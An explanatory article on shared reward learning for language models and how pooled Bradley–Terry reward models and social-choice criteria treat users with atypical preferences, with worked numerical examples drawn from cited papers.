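# Worst-case and average-case fairness to users with atypical preferences in shared reward learning

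## What is shared reward learning, and which users count as atypical?

Shared reward learning teaches an AI system what people want by pooling many people's judgements into one learned model of their preferences. Developers of large language models rely on it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two. Developers then use the preference model to train the system that everyone uses. Because people disagree, a system that serves its average user well may serve someone badly if few others in the data share their preferences. How the judgements are pooled and what makes the user unusual partly determine how badly the system serves that user, and whether a designer should judge it by its average user or its worst-served one.

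### From comparisons to a reward

Shared reward learning uses pairwise comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one they prefer. Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces with five or eight grades of preference between the two responses, though developers commonly reduce these to a record of which response was preferred before training. The preferred response need not be good, since it only had to be better than the other one. Professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models, so a user with unusual preferences may have no counterpart among the labellers.

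To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), the reward, and sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every response's reward changes no prediction. A reward model scores responses on this scale. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))) over all pairs (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *LoRe*).

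That sum does not record who made which choice. If a share p of the labellers prefer y to y′, the best-fitting reward gap between the two is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 when nine in ten prefer y and zero when opinion splits evenly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the even split with one user who wants a formal answer and another who wants a casual one. The two answers end up with nearly the same reward, and neither user gets what they asked for.

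The usual reward model is a language model with a small linear layer added. The language model condenses a prompt x and response y into a vector e(x, y) of d numbers, and the linear layer uses d weights to turn that vector into a single score. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses d = 4,096 in its experiments.

### From reward to policy

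The reward model answers no questions from users. That is the job of the policy, the language model whose responses developers tune to score well. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this stage of training, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert explains that the penalty is needed because the learned reward is only a proxy. Without it, a policy trained to maximize the proxy can drift into repeated text or sudden changes of language while its score keeps rising.

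The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y) / β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) uses the same form. If labellers prefer one response to another by nine to one, the reward gap between the two is 2.2. If the reference model also produces both responses equally often, the policy gives the majority's answer 90% of the time with β = 1, and almost 99% of the time with a weaker penalty of β = 0.5.

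In the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard, developers trained a language model to follow instructions, fitted a reward model, and then tuned the language model against the reward model. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds of training, and some developers merge several specialised models at the end, but learning from preferences is still one of the stages.

### Three designs

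The simplest design fits one reward to everybody's comparisons and tunes one policy to it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows the limits of this design with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can either give everyone the majority answer, which fails 49% of them every time, or mix the answers in proportion, which fails everyone about half the time.

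Another design fits one reward per group. Developers may define the groups by visible traits such as demographics, or an algorithm may cluster users by their recorded choices. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses clustering among other methods. Grouping helps because one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn from, a problem described in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Bose and colleagues object that groups are coarse. A user who fits no group neatly is still assigned the reward of one of them.

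The remaining design gives every user a reward of their own, built from common parts. A function φ maps each prompt and response to k numbers, the shared representation, which training learns from all users' data. Each user i has a user head wᵢ, a list of k weights, and the user's reward is the inner product of the two:

rᵢ(x, y) = ⟨wᵢ, φ(x, y)⟩.

Park and colleagues also analyse this design. Barreto and colleagues call the k numbers reward features, Bose and colleagues call them a reward basis, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) calls them base reward functions, but the algebra is the same.

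Users who share the same features φ can prefer opposite responses because their heads differ. In an example with k = 2, the first feature is length and the second is formality. A long, formal response has φ = (2, 1), and a short, casual one has φ = (0, 0). A user with head (1, 0.5) has a reward gap of 2.5 and picks the long response 92% of the time. A user with head (−1, 0.5) has a gap of −1.5 and picks it 18% of the time. Learned features are seldom this easy to label. Eldagla and colleagues point out that replacing the features with any invertible mixture of themselves, and undoing the mixture in the heads, leaves every user's reward unchanged. The features therefore matter only through the set of rewards they can produce.

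For a new user, the system freezes φ and fits only that user's head, which is a small logistic regression. About 30 comparisons were enough in Barreto and colleagues' experiments, though their users were simulated and liked or disliked each of 13 simple properties of a text.

### Why share at all

Fitting d weights to each user separately takes n·d parameters for n users. A shared representation that is linear in e(x, y) takes one common d-by-k matrix plus k weights per user, or d·k + n·k parameters in total.

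As a realistic example, Eldagla and colleagues use d = 4,096 and, in their main configuration, k = 8. They draw 200 users from Community Alignment, a large public preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. Separate models would need 819,200 weights, and the typical user would have only 225 yes-or-no answers to determine 4,096 of them. The shared design needs 32,768 + 1,600 = 34,368 numbers, of which only 8 per user depend on that user's answers alone. It needs fewer numbers than separate models once there are at least nine users, and each additional user adds 8 numbers instead of 4,096.

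The count somewhat overstates the contrast, because a fit that starts from a pretrained reward model, or that penalises large weights, does not have to learn 4,096 numbers from scratch. The contrast still holds, though. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *PAL* that fully separate models require needlessly large amounts of data from each user and generalise poorly.

It is less clear whether the heads help on real data. When Eldagla and colleagues deleted everything personal from their fitted heads, accuracy on held-out Community Alignment comparisons changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their method did recover personal preferences that they had planted in the data, so it can detect such differences. Real differences between these users may be weaker than the planted ones, or may take a form that the features don't capture.

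Users can share a reward model without putting all their comparisons on one server. In federated learning, each client, here usually one user or annotator, keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced the basic algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). In each round, the server sends the current model to a fraction of the clients, and each one trains it for some steps on its own data and returns the changed model. The server then averages the returned models, weighted by each client's number of examples, and starts the next round from that average. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad one, and FedAvg avoids this in practice by starting all clients from the same model in every round. Because of the weighting, a client with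 few comparisons has little effect on the average. With a shared representation, the server can average φ while each user's head stays on the user's own device.

### Three ways of being atypical

An atypical user is someone whose preferences few others in the training data share. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measure this in *PAFO* with a support rate, which is roughly how common a user's pattern of preferences is in the training population. They stress that datasets do not label this rarity and that it need not follow demographic lines. But a single rate does not distinguish between at least three problems, and what helps with one can be useless or harmful for another.

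Some users are hard to serve only because the system has little data about them. Suppose someone tries a recipe assistant, compares four pairs of answers and never rates anything again. Her tastes may be ordinary, but four comparisons are too few to distinguish her from a user with unusual tastes. More comparisons would solve the problem. Without them, the system can rely on data from other users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, writes each head as a population average plus a personal deviation, and recommends this for users who give only a few comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues split their heads in the same way and penalise large deviations, so that a user with little data stays close to the average. This caution seems justified, because when they fitted deviations for new users from five comparisons each, predictions were 1.2 percentage points less accurate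 than when they gave those users the average head.

Relying on the average gives the wrong answer for a member of a small group that wants the opposite of the majority. Chen and colleagues use the example of Reddit post summaries, where most users prefer the longer of two summaries and a minority prefer the shorter. Length matters to both groups, and their heads differ only in sign. Collecting more comparisons from everybody leaves a single reward just as wrong for the minority, because the fitted gap log(p / (1 − p)) depends on the proportion of comparisons favoring each side, not on the number collected. A separate reward for the group or a head for each user helps. Chen and colleagues' model, which builds each user's reward from two learned prototypes, predicted about 93% of choices for users in the training data and 92% for new users who had supplied ten comparisons each. A standard method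 that treats all users alike predicted 59% and 55%. The test is easy because length alone decides every label, but it shows that a shared representation can work for users with opposite preferences.

However, the heads must be able to express opposite preferences. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. With a single shared feature, this gives every user the same ranking of responses. Eldagla and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated population whose members often made opposite choices. With one feature, the non-negative rule gave 51% accuracy, about the same as chance, while allowing weights of either sign gave 89%. The non-negative rule needed a second feature to catch up, presumably because that feature could represent the opposite direction.

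A user can also be atypical by caring about something that almost nobody else cares about. For example, a blind man whose screen reader handles tables badly may want the same content in plain sentences. If hardly any labeller chose responses on that ground, a feature for tables does little to reduce the training loss, so none of the k features is likely to track tables. Suppose φ gives the same values to two responses of equal length and formality, only one of which contains a table. The reward gap between them is then zero for every possible head. The model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, although he would choose the plain version every time, and further comparisons from him cannot change that prediction while φ stays fixed. His divergence from the shared representation is the part of his true reward that no head can express.

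Fixing this requires changing the representation itself. Developers can recruit labellers who share the concern, raise k, or add a feature by hand, an option that Barreto and colleagues count among the advantages of a linear design. They also warn that if k is too large, the model may become a set of independent reward models and lose the benefit of sharing. In their experiments, when the features came from a model that had never distinguished between labellers, adding personal weights did not improve on that model's predictions. Much of the theory excludes this problem by assumption. Park and colleagues assume that every user's true reward fits the shared representation exactly and that the users' heads together cover every direction of it, a condition called user diversity. Kang requires coverage only of the directions that can change which response is best for someone. Even so, a direction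 that matters to only one person can be learned only from that person's data.

In practice these problems overlap. Zhao and colleagues observe that users with less common preferences may also supply fewer or noisier comparisons, so low accuracy for a user doesn't show which problem is the cause. More comparisons from the same user can help identify it. If a freely fitted head improves steadily with more data, the main problem was probably too little data. If the head settles on weights opposed to the average, that suggests the user's preferences really do conflict with the majority's. The worrying case is a user who chooses consistently but whose choices the model stops getting better at predicting, because the features then probably omit something that user cares about.

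## What does it mean to be fair to the worst-served user?

Researchers use several definitions of fairness, and these can disagree about which of two policies is fairer. For example, policy A might give nine users a utility of 0.9 and a tenth user 0.1, while policy B gives all ten users 0.7. A user's utility, uᵢ(π), is their own reward averaged over the prompts they send and policy π's responses. The example assumes that 0.7 means the same thing for every user, which is the hardest part to justify.

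### The criteria

Mean utility is 0.82 for A and 0.70 for B. The worst-served user's utility, or the minimum over users, is 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. Researchers often use the minimum over groups instead, which is the lowest of the groups' average utilities.

A user may have low utility because no policy could please them. One way to allow for this is to measure each user's loss, which is the highest utility any policy could give them minus the utility they get. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines this loss for groups, with the KL penalty counted in both terms, and calls it the alignment gap. The fairest policy is then the one whose largest loss is smallest, and it need not be the one with the highest minimum utility. Suppose no policy can give Ann more than 0.3, while Ben could get 1. Policy C gives Ann 0.3 and Ben 0.5. Policy D gives Ann 0.25 and Ben 0.95. C has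 the higher minimum utility, but D is fairer by this measure because its largest loss is 0.05, while C's is 0.5.

A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off. Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to groups, comparing a new model with a baseline. Moving from A to B harms nine users and moving from B to A harms one, so neither move is a Pareto improvement. The criterion is attractive because it never weighs one person's gain against another's loss. However, it does not test whether the baseline itself is fair. A designer who starts from A can never reach B through Pareto improvements, even if the nine users would barely notice the harm.

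Dispersion measures describe how unequal users' results are. Zhao and colleagues compute three of them on users' accuracies, meaning the share of each user's held-out comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between two randomly drawn users, divided by twice the mean. The third measure is the slope of a line fitted to accuracy against users' support rates. A positive slope means the model predicts common preferences better than rare ones.

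The table compares the two policies on these criteria, assuming that the best policy for each user would give that user 1.0. The slope calculation also assumes that the nine users share one set of preferences, so their support rate is 0.9 and the tenth user's is 0.1.

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.82 | 0.70 | A |
| Minimum over users | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |
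| Minimum over two groups of five | 0.74 | 0.70 | A |
| Largest loss against own optimum | 0.90 | 0.30 | B |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.29 | 0 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.09 | 0 | B |
| Slope on support rate | 1.0 | 0 | B |

Dispersion alone is a poor guide because it ignores how well users are served. A policy that gave all ten users 0.1 would score zero on all three measures and so look fairer than A, although it would hurt nine users and help nobody. Zhao and colleagues warn that fairness may improve because overall utility falls, so they report accuracy alongside dispersion. The slope can also miss a badly served user whose preferences are common. If A gave 0.1 to one of the nine typical users and 0.9 to everyone else, including the atypical user, the slope would be −0.11, as if the model slightly favoured rare preferences.

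Accuracy is easier to measure than utility because counting correct predictions does not require judging how strongly two people feel. But it treats trivial and serious errors alike, and the highest achievable accuracy differs between users. Even a perfect reward model would be wrong more often about users whose rewards differ little between options. Low accuracy may therefore reflect a user's mild preferences, which the model already predicts as well as possible.

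### The case for the mean and the case for the minimum

Utilitarians rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that if each person's preferences over gambles and society's preferences all obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) likewise argues from accepted axioms that a reward model should add up its users' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, but treating users alike means weighting them equally, which gives the mean.

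Harsanyi also imagined someone who must choose for society and has an equal chance of being any of its members. That person would choose A, expecting 0.82 from it and 0.70 from B. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but gave the chooser no probabilities, and argued that such a person would guard against the worst position. He also objected that utilitarianism sets one person's losses against another's gains as if a single person had both. If the group moves from A to B, the nine users lose 1.8 in total and the tenth gains only 0.6, but no single person loses 1.8, because each of the nine loses 0.2.

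The two sides also disagree about gambles. Suppose one answer gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Both answers have a minimum of 0. If the system tosses a coin between them, each person has an expected utility of 0.5, so the minimum of their expected utilities rises to 0.5. Ranking the coin toss above either answer violates the expected-utility axioms, under which a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them. A utilitarian takes that as a reason to reject the minimum. An egalitarian can answer that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance, so society's preferences should not obey those axioms.

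When a system answers many prompts, fairness depends heavily on whether the same person keeps losing. If every user got 0.9 on nine prompts out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth, everyone's average would be 0.82, so the mean and the minimum across users would be equal. Atypical users are the hard case because their losses don't even out across prompts.

What the utilities represent also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that Rawls applied his principle to primary goods, not to welfare. Primary goods are things such as rights and income that people need whatever else they want. A blind man who needs answers his screen reader can handle has roughly this kind of claim. A user who would merely like shorter summaries has a weaker claim, even if a reward model gives the two preferences equal strength.

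Rawls endorsed a refinement of minimum utility called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. If two policies give the worst-served user the same utility but one is better for everybody else, minimum utility ranks them equally, while leximin ranks the better one higher.

A theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 suggests that there are few alternatives between the two positions. They assumed that people's utilities are fully comparable and that the ranking of policies stays the same if everyone's utility is rescaled or shifted by the same amount. They also required that the ranking treat people alike, respect Pareto improvements, and ignore anyone who is indifferent among all the options. Finally, they required minimal equity, which means that the person who will be best off anyway must not always get their way. The only rules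 that satisfy all these conditions and some technical ones are leximin and rules that follow the sum of utilities except possibly when sums tie.

### Between the mean and the minimum

Park and colleagues nevertheless define a whole family of criteria that runs from one to the other and beyond. With n users, the score is

Mₐ = (1/a) · log[(1/n) · Σᵢ exp(a·uᵢ)],

with M₀ defined as the mean. As a falls towards minus infinity the score approaches the minimum, and as a rises towards plus infinity it approaches the maximum. B scores 0.7 at every value of a, because all its users have the same utility. A's score depends on a:

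| a | Score of A | Weight on the tenth user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 10% |
| −2 | 0.73 | 35% |
| −3 | 0.67 | 55% |
| −10 | 0.33 | over 99% |
| Minus infinity | 0.10 | 100% |

The last column shows the tenth user's weight, which is exp(a·u₁₀) divided by the sum of exp(a·uᵢ) over all users. The score rises at this rate when that user's utility rises slightly. Policy A scores higher at a = −2 and policy B at a = −3, and the ranking switches at about a = −2.54.

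That value is specific to ten users. If A served 99 users at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the ranking would change at about a = −7.2. A developer who fixes a in advance therefore gives a badly served person less protection as the population grows, whereas the minimum protects that person regardless of numbers. The value also depends on the utility scale. If the same utilities ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, B would already win at a = −0.3. The family avoids Deschamps and Gevers's theorem because, for a between zero and minus infinity, rescaling everyone's utility can change the ranking.

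Park and colleagues derive the family from six axioms. One of them, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving utility from a better-off user to a worse-off one, without changing the total or reversing their positions, count as an improvement. Only negative values of a, the egalitarian half of the family, satisfy it. Taken strictly, the axioms therefore exclude the mean (a = 0), which the transfer leaves unchanged, and positive values of a, for which it lowers the score.

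Other compromises do not always protect the tenth user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. It compares a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but the even response has higher Nash welfare, since 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. In the ten-user example, A still has the higher Nash welfare, at 0.039 to 0.028.

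A designer also has to decide what to aggregate. Park and colleagues apply the formula to users' rewards for each response, then look for a policy with a high average score. Chakraborty and colleagues aggregate each group's utility from the policy as a whole. The two methods can give different results, as in the coin toss between Ann's answer and Ben's. Taking the minimum for each response separately gives both answers, and any mixture of them, a score of 0, so a policy gets no credit for taking turns. Taking the minimum of the users' expected utilities gives an even mixture a score of 0.5.

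Criteria near the minimum can also give one dishonest person a lot of influence. In an example from Park and colleagues, labellers report the probability that each of two answers is the better one. All but one report 0.2 and 0.8, and the last believes the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the dissenter reports this honestly, the rule takes the lowest number reported for each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to 1/3 and 2/3. If the dissenter instead reports about 0.87 and 0.13, the result is 0.6 and 0.4, which matches the dissenter's own opinion. This works however many other labellers there are. Park and colleagues propose charging labellers for the effect their reports have on others, which removes the incentive to lie but would be an unusual way to collect preference data.

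### Can anyone compare two users' utilities?

All of this assumes that the tenth user's 0.1 is really lower than the others' 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes level comparisons, such as whether Ann is better off than Ben, from unit comparisons, such as whether Ann gains more from a change than Ben loses. Comparing policies by their mean utility requires only unit comparisons, because a constant added to one person's utility under every policy cancels out. Comparing them by their minimum requires level comparisons, because it involves identifying who is worst off.

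*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that preference data contain no information about the absolute level of a reward, because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards. When each user has their own reward, each reward therefore has a separate additive constant that no amount of preference data can determine.

Suppose the true constant for the tenth user is higher than the developer assumed, so that both policies give this user 0.8 more. A now gives everyone 0.9, while B gives nine users 0.7 and the tenth 1.5. The minimum is now 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, so the ranking has reversed. It also reverses at a = −3, where A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.73. On the mean, A still leads by 0.12. The change in the constant doesn't affect any user's predicted choices. In their appendix, Park and colleagues state one of their six axioms, translation independence,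 as if each user could have a separate constant, but only the mean satisfies that version. The other members of the family keep their rankings only when everyone's utility shifts by the same amount.

Unit comparisons are easier to justify, but they too depend on an assumption. If one user picks the better response 95% of the time and another does so 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns them reward gaps of about 3 and 1, assuming that both choose with the same amount of noise. But the less consistent user may care just as much and have been tired or reading in a second language, in which case the mean would give that user too little weight.

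Pooling answers without recording who gave them removes still more information, even if the noise assumption holds. If every user is indifferent between responses y and y′, each response wins half the time. The win rate is also 50% if a fifth of users prefer y by 5 units and the rest prefer y′ by about 0.5, but in that case y has the higher mean utility by about 0.6. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity affects every standard choice model in which the probability of choosing a response is not a linear function of the reward gap. They add that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two responses an egalitarian should choose, because general indifference produces the same data as an even split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preferences.

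A developer who wants to use the minimum must therefore choose a zero point for each user, and every choice implies a judgement about who is equally well off. Park and colleagues' algorithms subtract the reward that a user would expect from a reference set of responses. Comparing the results between users would treat everyone as equally well off under the reference. Another option is to set each user's worst response to 0 and best to 1. A standard objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this scale puts a person who is content with cheap food on the same level as someone satisfied only by caviar.

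In the loss against each user's own optimum, the unknown constant appears in both terms and cancels. This loss requires comparing only units of utility across users, so it is easier to defend with preference data than minimum utility. Using it still involves a value judgment, because it counts users as equally well served when each has their own best policy, and so it shares some of the caviar problem. A user whose ideal assistant would be far better than any shared policy will have a large loss and a strong claim on the designer's attention, even if they are quite happy with what they have.

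### What a group minimum can hide

Taking the minimum over groups instead of individuals can hide the user it is meant to protect. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's preference for one response over another as the share of its members who prefer it, which averages out disagreement within the group. In the ten-user example, A gives a group of m users that includes the tenth an average utility of 0.9 − 0.8/m, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.74 for a group of five. Once the group has more than four members, its average exceeds the 0.7 that B would provide, so the group minimum is higher under A even though the tenth user still gets 0.1.

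A group's average hides less when its members want similar things, so averages for clusters based on recorded choices should hide less than averages for demographic groups. But one user who fits no cluster still has little effect on a large cluster's average.

There is still a good statistical reason to use groups, because individual scores are noisy. Zhao and colleagues test one set of 100 simulated users on 20 comparisons each. If the model's true accuracy were 80% for every user, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them scored 55% or lower by luck. The lowest individual score can therefore look like serious unfairness where none exists. Averaging over a group reduces this noise, but it also hides real differences between the group's members. More test comparisons per user would reduce the noise without hiding those differences.

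### Worst case over users, worst case over problems

Papers on preference learning often use "worst case" to mean the hardest problem an algorithm might face, rather than the outcome for the worst-served user. Minimax results in statistics use this sense, where a problem consists of the users' true rewards and the process that generates the data. An algorithm can do well on the hardest problem and still treat one user badly. For example, if its mean loss over ten users is at most 0.1 on every problem, one user could still lose 1.0 every time while the other nine lose nothing.

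Park and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind. Whatever algorithm a developer uses, some problem causes a loss of at least a constant times Λ·√(k/m), where k is the number of shared features, m is the number of comparisons per user, and Λ limits how poorly those comparisons cover the responses that a good policy would give. One version of the bound applies to each user's own policy. Another applies to a single policy scored by the family Mₐ, at any finite a. At a = 0, this second version describes the hardest problem for the average user, so it is a worst case over problems and an average over users.

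Their algorithm for personalised policies also contains a max-min step, but it takes the minimum over possible rewards for a single user, not over users. For each user, it picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all the rewards that fit the data reasonably well. This protects the user against errors caused by too little data.

Halpern and colleagues discuss distortion, the highest possible mean utility divided by the mean utility a policy achieves. They take its largest value over all the sets of user rewards that could have produced the observed comparisons. This worst case is over what the developer doesn't know, and the measure still uses mean utility. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion from anonymous Bradley–Terry comparisons, up to lower-order terms. This max-min method chooses the policy with the best chance of being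 preferred to its strongest rival, so its minimum is over rival policies. With two possible answers and no KL penalty, it gives everyone the majority's answer, however narrow the majority.

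## Why does one reward trained on everyone's data fail some users?

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns how often each response wins, but not that the wins and losses came from different people. A policy tuned on this reward may therefore give a minority almost nothing it wants. It may also serve users worse on average than another policy would, because win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Either failure can occur without the other.

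### A population divided 90 to 10

Suppose 90% of users prefer response X, 10% prefer response Y, and everyone always picks their favourite. If g is the reward gap r(X) − r(Y), the average training loss per comparison is

L(g) = −0.9 · log σ(g) − 0.1 · log σ(−g).

The derivative of this loss is σ(g) − 0.9, so the best fit has σ(g) = 0.9, which gives g = log 9, or about 2.2. Identical users who each picked X nine times out of ten would produce the same fit, so the model in effect treats the minority's choices as occasional slips by people who like X.

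If the reference model produces X and Y equally often, the tuned policy's odds of giving X are 9^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, it gives Y 10% of the time, but with β = 0.1 only about once in 3.5 billion answers. Users who want Y get it no more often than anyone else, because the policy cannot distinguish them from other users. If the reference model instead produced Y nine times as often as X, tuning with β = 1 would make the two equally likely.

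Real users are less consistent. Suppose the majority has a true reward gap of 3 in favour of X and the minority has a gap of 3 in favour of Y, so that each user picks their own favourite about 95% of the time. X then wins 86% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 1.8, which matches neither group's gap nor the population average of 2.4. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the user described by such a reward a "mythical user". With β = 1 and a reference model that picks X and Y equally often, the alignment gap (the loss against a group's own best policy, KL penalty included) is 2.23 for the minority and 0.06 for the majority.

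### A lower bound on the minority's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about this loss. They measure how far apart two groups are by total variation distance. For a single pair of responses, that is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking X, or about 0.91 in the example. For a group that supplies a share η of the data, the theorem states that

alignment gap ≥ C · ε(1 − η) / (β²D²).

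D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. C depends on how much the features vary and on the smallest probability the policy assigns to any response. ε measures the group's isolation as its distance from some other group j minus the largest distance between j and any of the remaining groups. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them.

The proof starts by showing that the pooled fit learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. This average is at least ε(1 − η) away from the isolated group's own probabilities. In the example, the pooled probability of picking X is 0.86, which is 0.81 away from the minority's probability and 0.09 away from the majority's. Because the probabilities differ, the pooled reward must also differ from the isolated group's reward, which leads to a different policy and a loss for that group.

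Once a group is small, its exact size hardly matters. Shrinking it from 10% to 1% of the data raises 1 − η only from 0.90 to 0.99, so the bound depends mostly on how distinctive the group's preferences are. The published bound is also stronger than its proof supports. The loss depends on the square of the reward mismatch, but Chakraborty and colleagues leave ε(1 − η) unsquared in the last step. Squaring it lowers the factor from 0.81 to 0.66 in the example, and from 0.1 to 0.01 for a group whose preferences are only slightly unusual.

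The theorem assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in bounded features, a minimum probability for every response, and one group that is farther from the rest than any other. It also assumes that a single reward can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities, which is not always possible with three or more responses. Even when all these assumptions hold, the "impossibility" result compares the shared policy with the one that the group would choose for itself. No single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different things, so some of the loss would remain however the developer trained the shared policy, including under the max-min objective that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

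Their experiments used GPT-4 to simulate users. One group wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted 67% and 70% of the two groups' choices. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The tuned policies showed a similar pattern on this and two other pairs of opposed tastes. At ten to one, the minority's win rate against the starting model was 45% or 46% in all three cases, so tuning had apparently left the minority slightly worse off. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so none of these win rates is conclusive alone.

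### When the pooled reward misses the average too

In the 90/10 example, X at least has the higher average reward. If the minority cares more, the response that wins most comparisons can have the lower average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a response that 90% of users slightly prefer to the alternative, with a reward gap of 0.5, and that the other 10% find offensive, with a gap of −10.5. Its average reward is 0.6 lower than the alternative's, but it wins 56% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.24 higher. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the tuned policy gives the offensive response 92% of the time. A policy tuned on the true average reward would give it about once in 400 answers.

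This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out, so a user who already rejects a response almost every time can barely lower its win rate by disliking it more. If the offended users' gap grew from −10.5 to −1,000, the win rate would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same effect as a weighting of users. When rewards are linear and the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the same direction as a weighted average of users' heads. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. A 50/50 choice has a variance of 0.25 and a choice made with 99% certainty has a variance of 0.0099, so undecided users can count about 25 times as much as decided ones.

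With more than two responses, the learned reward also depends on which pairs the labellers saw. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the pooled choice frequencies, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If no reward fits every pair, the learned reward fits common pairs best and may fit rare ones poorly.

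When the responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a response beats an alternative drawn from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One type values two responses at 6 and 1, and the other values them at 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average reward and the higher Borda count. Adding a third response, which both types value at 2 and neither likes best, gives the first response the highest Borda count, 0.62 against 0.55 for the second, even though the average rewards of the original two haven't changed.

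Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Varying how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

When a linear reward has too few features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one response below another even when every user prefers the first, according to a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that reweighting the training loss can prevent this.

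### What it takes to recover the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the natural target for a single policy. Comparisons determine each user's reward only up to an unknown added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of users' rewards rank responses the same way whatever those constants are, which excludes the minimum and Nash welfare. But the proof covers only rules that score a response using users' rewards for that response alone. A rule based on how far a response falls short of each user's best response subtracts one reward from another, so the constants cancel and the result does not apply.

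A proof shows that if there are at least two types of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. To learn it, a developer must either assume something about how users differ or collect information beyond these comparisons.

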